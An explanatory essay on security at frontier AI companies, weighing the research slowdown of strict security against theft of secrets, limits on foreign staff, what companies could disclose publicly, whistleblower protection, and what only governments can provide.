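The most common objection to strict security is that it slows research and could lose the lead it is meant to protect. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a country is better off keeping 90% of its speed and all of its secrets than working at full speed and having everything stolen immediately. He adds that a company that accepted a 10% slowdown alone might lose to its American competitors, but if they all accepted it, none would fall behind the others and the country would keep its advantage.

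That comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. The earlier example, in which theft keeps a rival three months behind on each technique instead of nine, allows a more moderate estimate. Perfect security would preserve six months of lead. A 10% slowdown loses a tenth of a year's progress every year, so the cost catches up with the benefit after

0.5 years / 0.1 = 5 years

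Until then the company is further ahead with the security than without it. If the measures slow research by 30%, the benefit lasts only 20 months, and if they stop only half the theft, these periods are half as long. The calculation treats the rival's own progress as independent of the leader's. A rival that relied mainly on copying would slow down when the leader did, which would make security more worthwhile.

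Aschenbrenner offers the 10% figure as an illustration, and nobody has shown that a company could reach ISL4 or ISL5 with so little disruption. His argument is strongest for the lower levels, where RAND's experts also expected little disruption.

He also argues that companies should start early, because a government that suddenly recognised the danger would impose much harsher rules all at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks can take years to set up, so a company that waits until it needs ISL5 will not get it in time.

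### Foreign researchers

ISL5 would exclude most foreign staff from certain secrets, since RAND gives Americans with security clearances as its example of who should have access. A large share of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and many could not get a clearance. Design & Reuse reported concern that OpenAI's focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry.

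RAND's examples of recruited insiders include Ana Montes, who spied for ideological reasons, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for money. Both were American citizens with security clearances, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped them.

Toner asked Congress for "a scalpel" rather than a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She wants companies to be able to identify individuals who shouldn't have access to the most sensitive secrets and to monitor those who do. Compartments help because they let a company apply strict checks to a few dozen people and leave everyone else's work open to foreign colleagues. But a foreign researcher who can never join the most important project may leave, possibly for a competitor abroad. That risk grows with the number of secrets a company puts behind the strictest rules.

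### What companies can disclose

Secrecy can also hide dangers from the public. A company that calls everything a trade secret could conceal a model's alarming test results as easily as a new optimizer. Toner argues that the information the public most needs is mostly not the information a competitor would want. She lists five things that companies could share without giving away how they build their models:

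- the results of tests of a model's abilities and risks
- the goals and rules that a company trains the model to follow
- the company's reasons for believing that its safety precautions are sufficient
- how much it uses AI internally and how far it has automated its own research
- warnings from employees about risks to public safety

She would let companies keep architectural details, training recipes and full datasets secret. Some other information, such as tests of whether a model can help design weapons, could go only to the government. Independent auditors could review other sensitive material in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She adds that the information is already on company systems that spies may reach, so keeping it on a secure government network would not necessarily be riskier.

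RAND notes that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from published test results. A detailed account of how a company automated its research could also reveal its methods. But companies already publish test results to sell models, which weakens the case for withholding unflattering ones.

Strict security could make employees afraid to raise safety concerns, because at ISL4 a company monitors some employees' communications and reviews what they publish. RAND requires whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but specifically for reports of security problems. Toner says existing American laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, which leaves out risks that are serious but lawful. She urged Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover such risks.

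Barnett and Scher raise a further difficulty with very strong security. Countries might restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage any that became too dangerous, but only if each could see what the others were doing. That would require security good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but not foreign governments. A company that reached ISL5 would prevent other countries from seeing its work, and they might assume it was dangerous.

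### What only governments can provide

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could reach level 3 of RAND's framework for protecting model weights in about a year and level 4 in two or three years with its own money. Level 5 would take at least five years and need active help from national-security agencies. They give no separate estimate for algorithmic secrets, which are harder to confine to a few machines, so protecting training code would probably take longer.

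A company has no legal authority to run counterintelligence operations against foreign spies, grant security clearances or threaten leakers with prison. It also has no commercial reason to pay for all the protection a country might want, since much of the benefit goes to the public. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments share the cost and offer secure sites, perhaps at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Government hackers could also test companies' defences with techniques that private testers don't have.

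The paper proposes adapting government background checks to vet people who handle weights, private codebases or new techniques. An ordinary employer checks for a criminal record and confirms past jobs, while a clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental-health treatment and social media, and may involve a polygraph test. A lighter version would look only for certain risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. The paper warns that overly strict vetting could slow research and put off talented applicants. Toner notes that state employment laws may discourage even voluntary vetting and monitoring, and wants Congress to consider removing such barriers.

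These checks would create new secrets to protect. Aschenbrenner, who favours government involvement, lists the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government among the things hackers have achieved. A file on an AI researcher's debts and foreign relatives would be very useful to a spy looking for recruits.

Sharing threat intelligence would be less intrusive. The experts ranked it second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. An intelligence agency may know which company a foreign group is targeting, and one company may recognise an attack that another has already suffered. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation have small voluntary programmes. Toner recommends expanding them and making sure slow clearances don't keep company staff from seeing the warnings. She also wants the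 Justice Department to confirm that AI companies may cooperate on defence without breaking antitrust law, because their lawyers have been advising them to limit what they tell one another.
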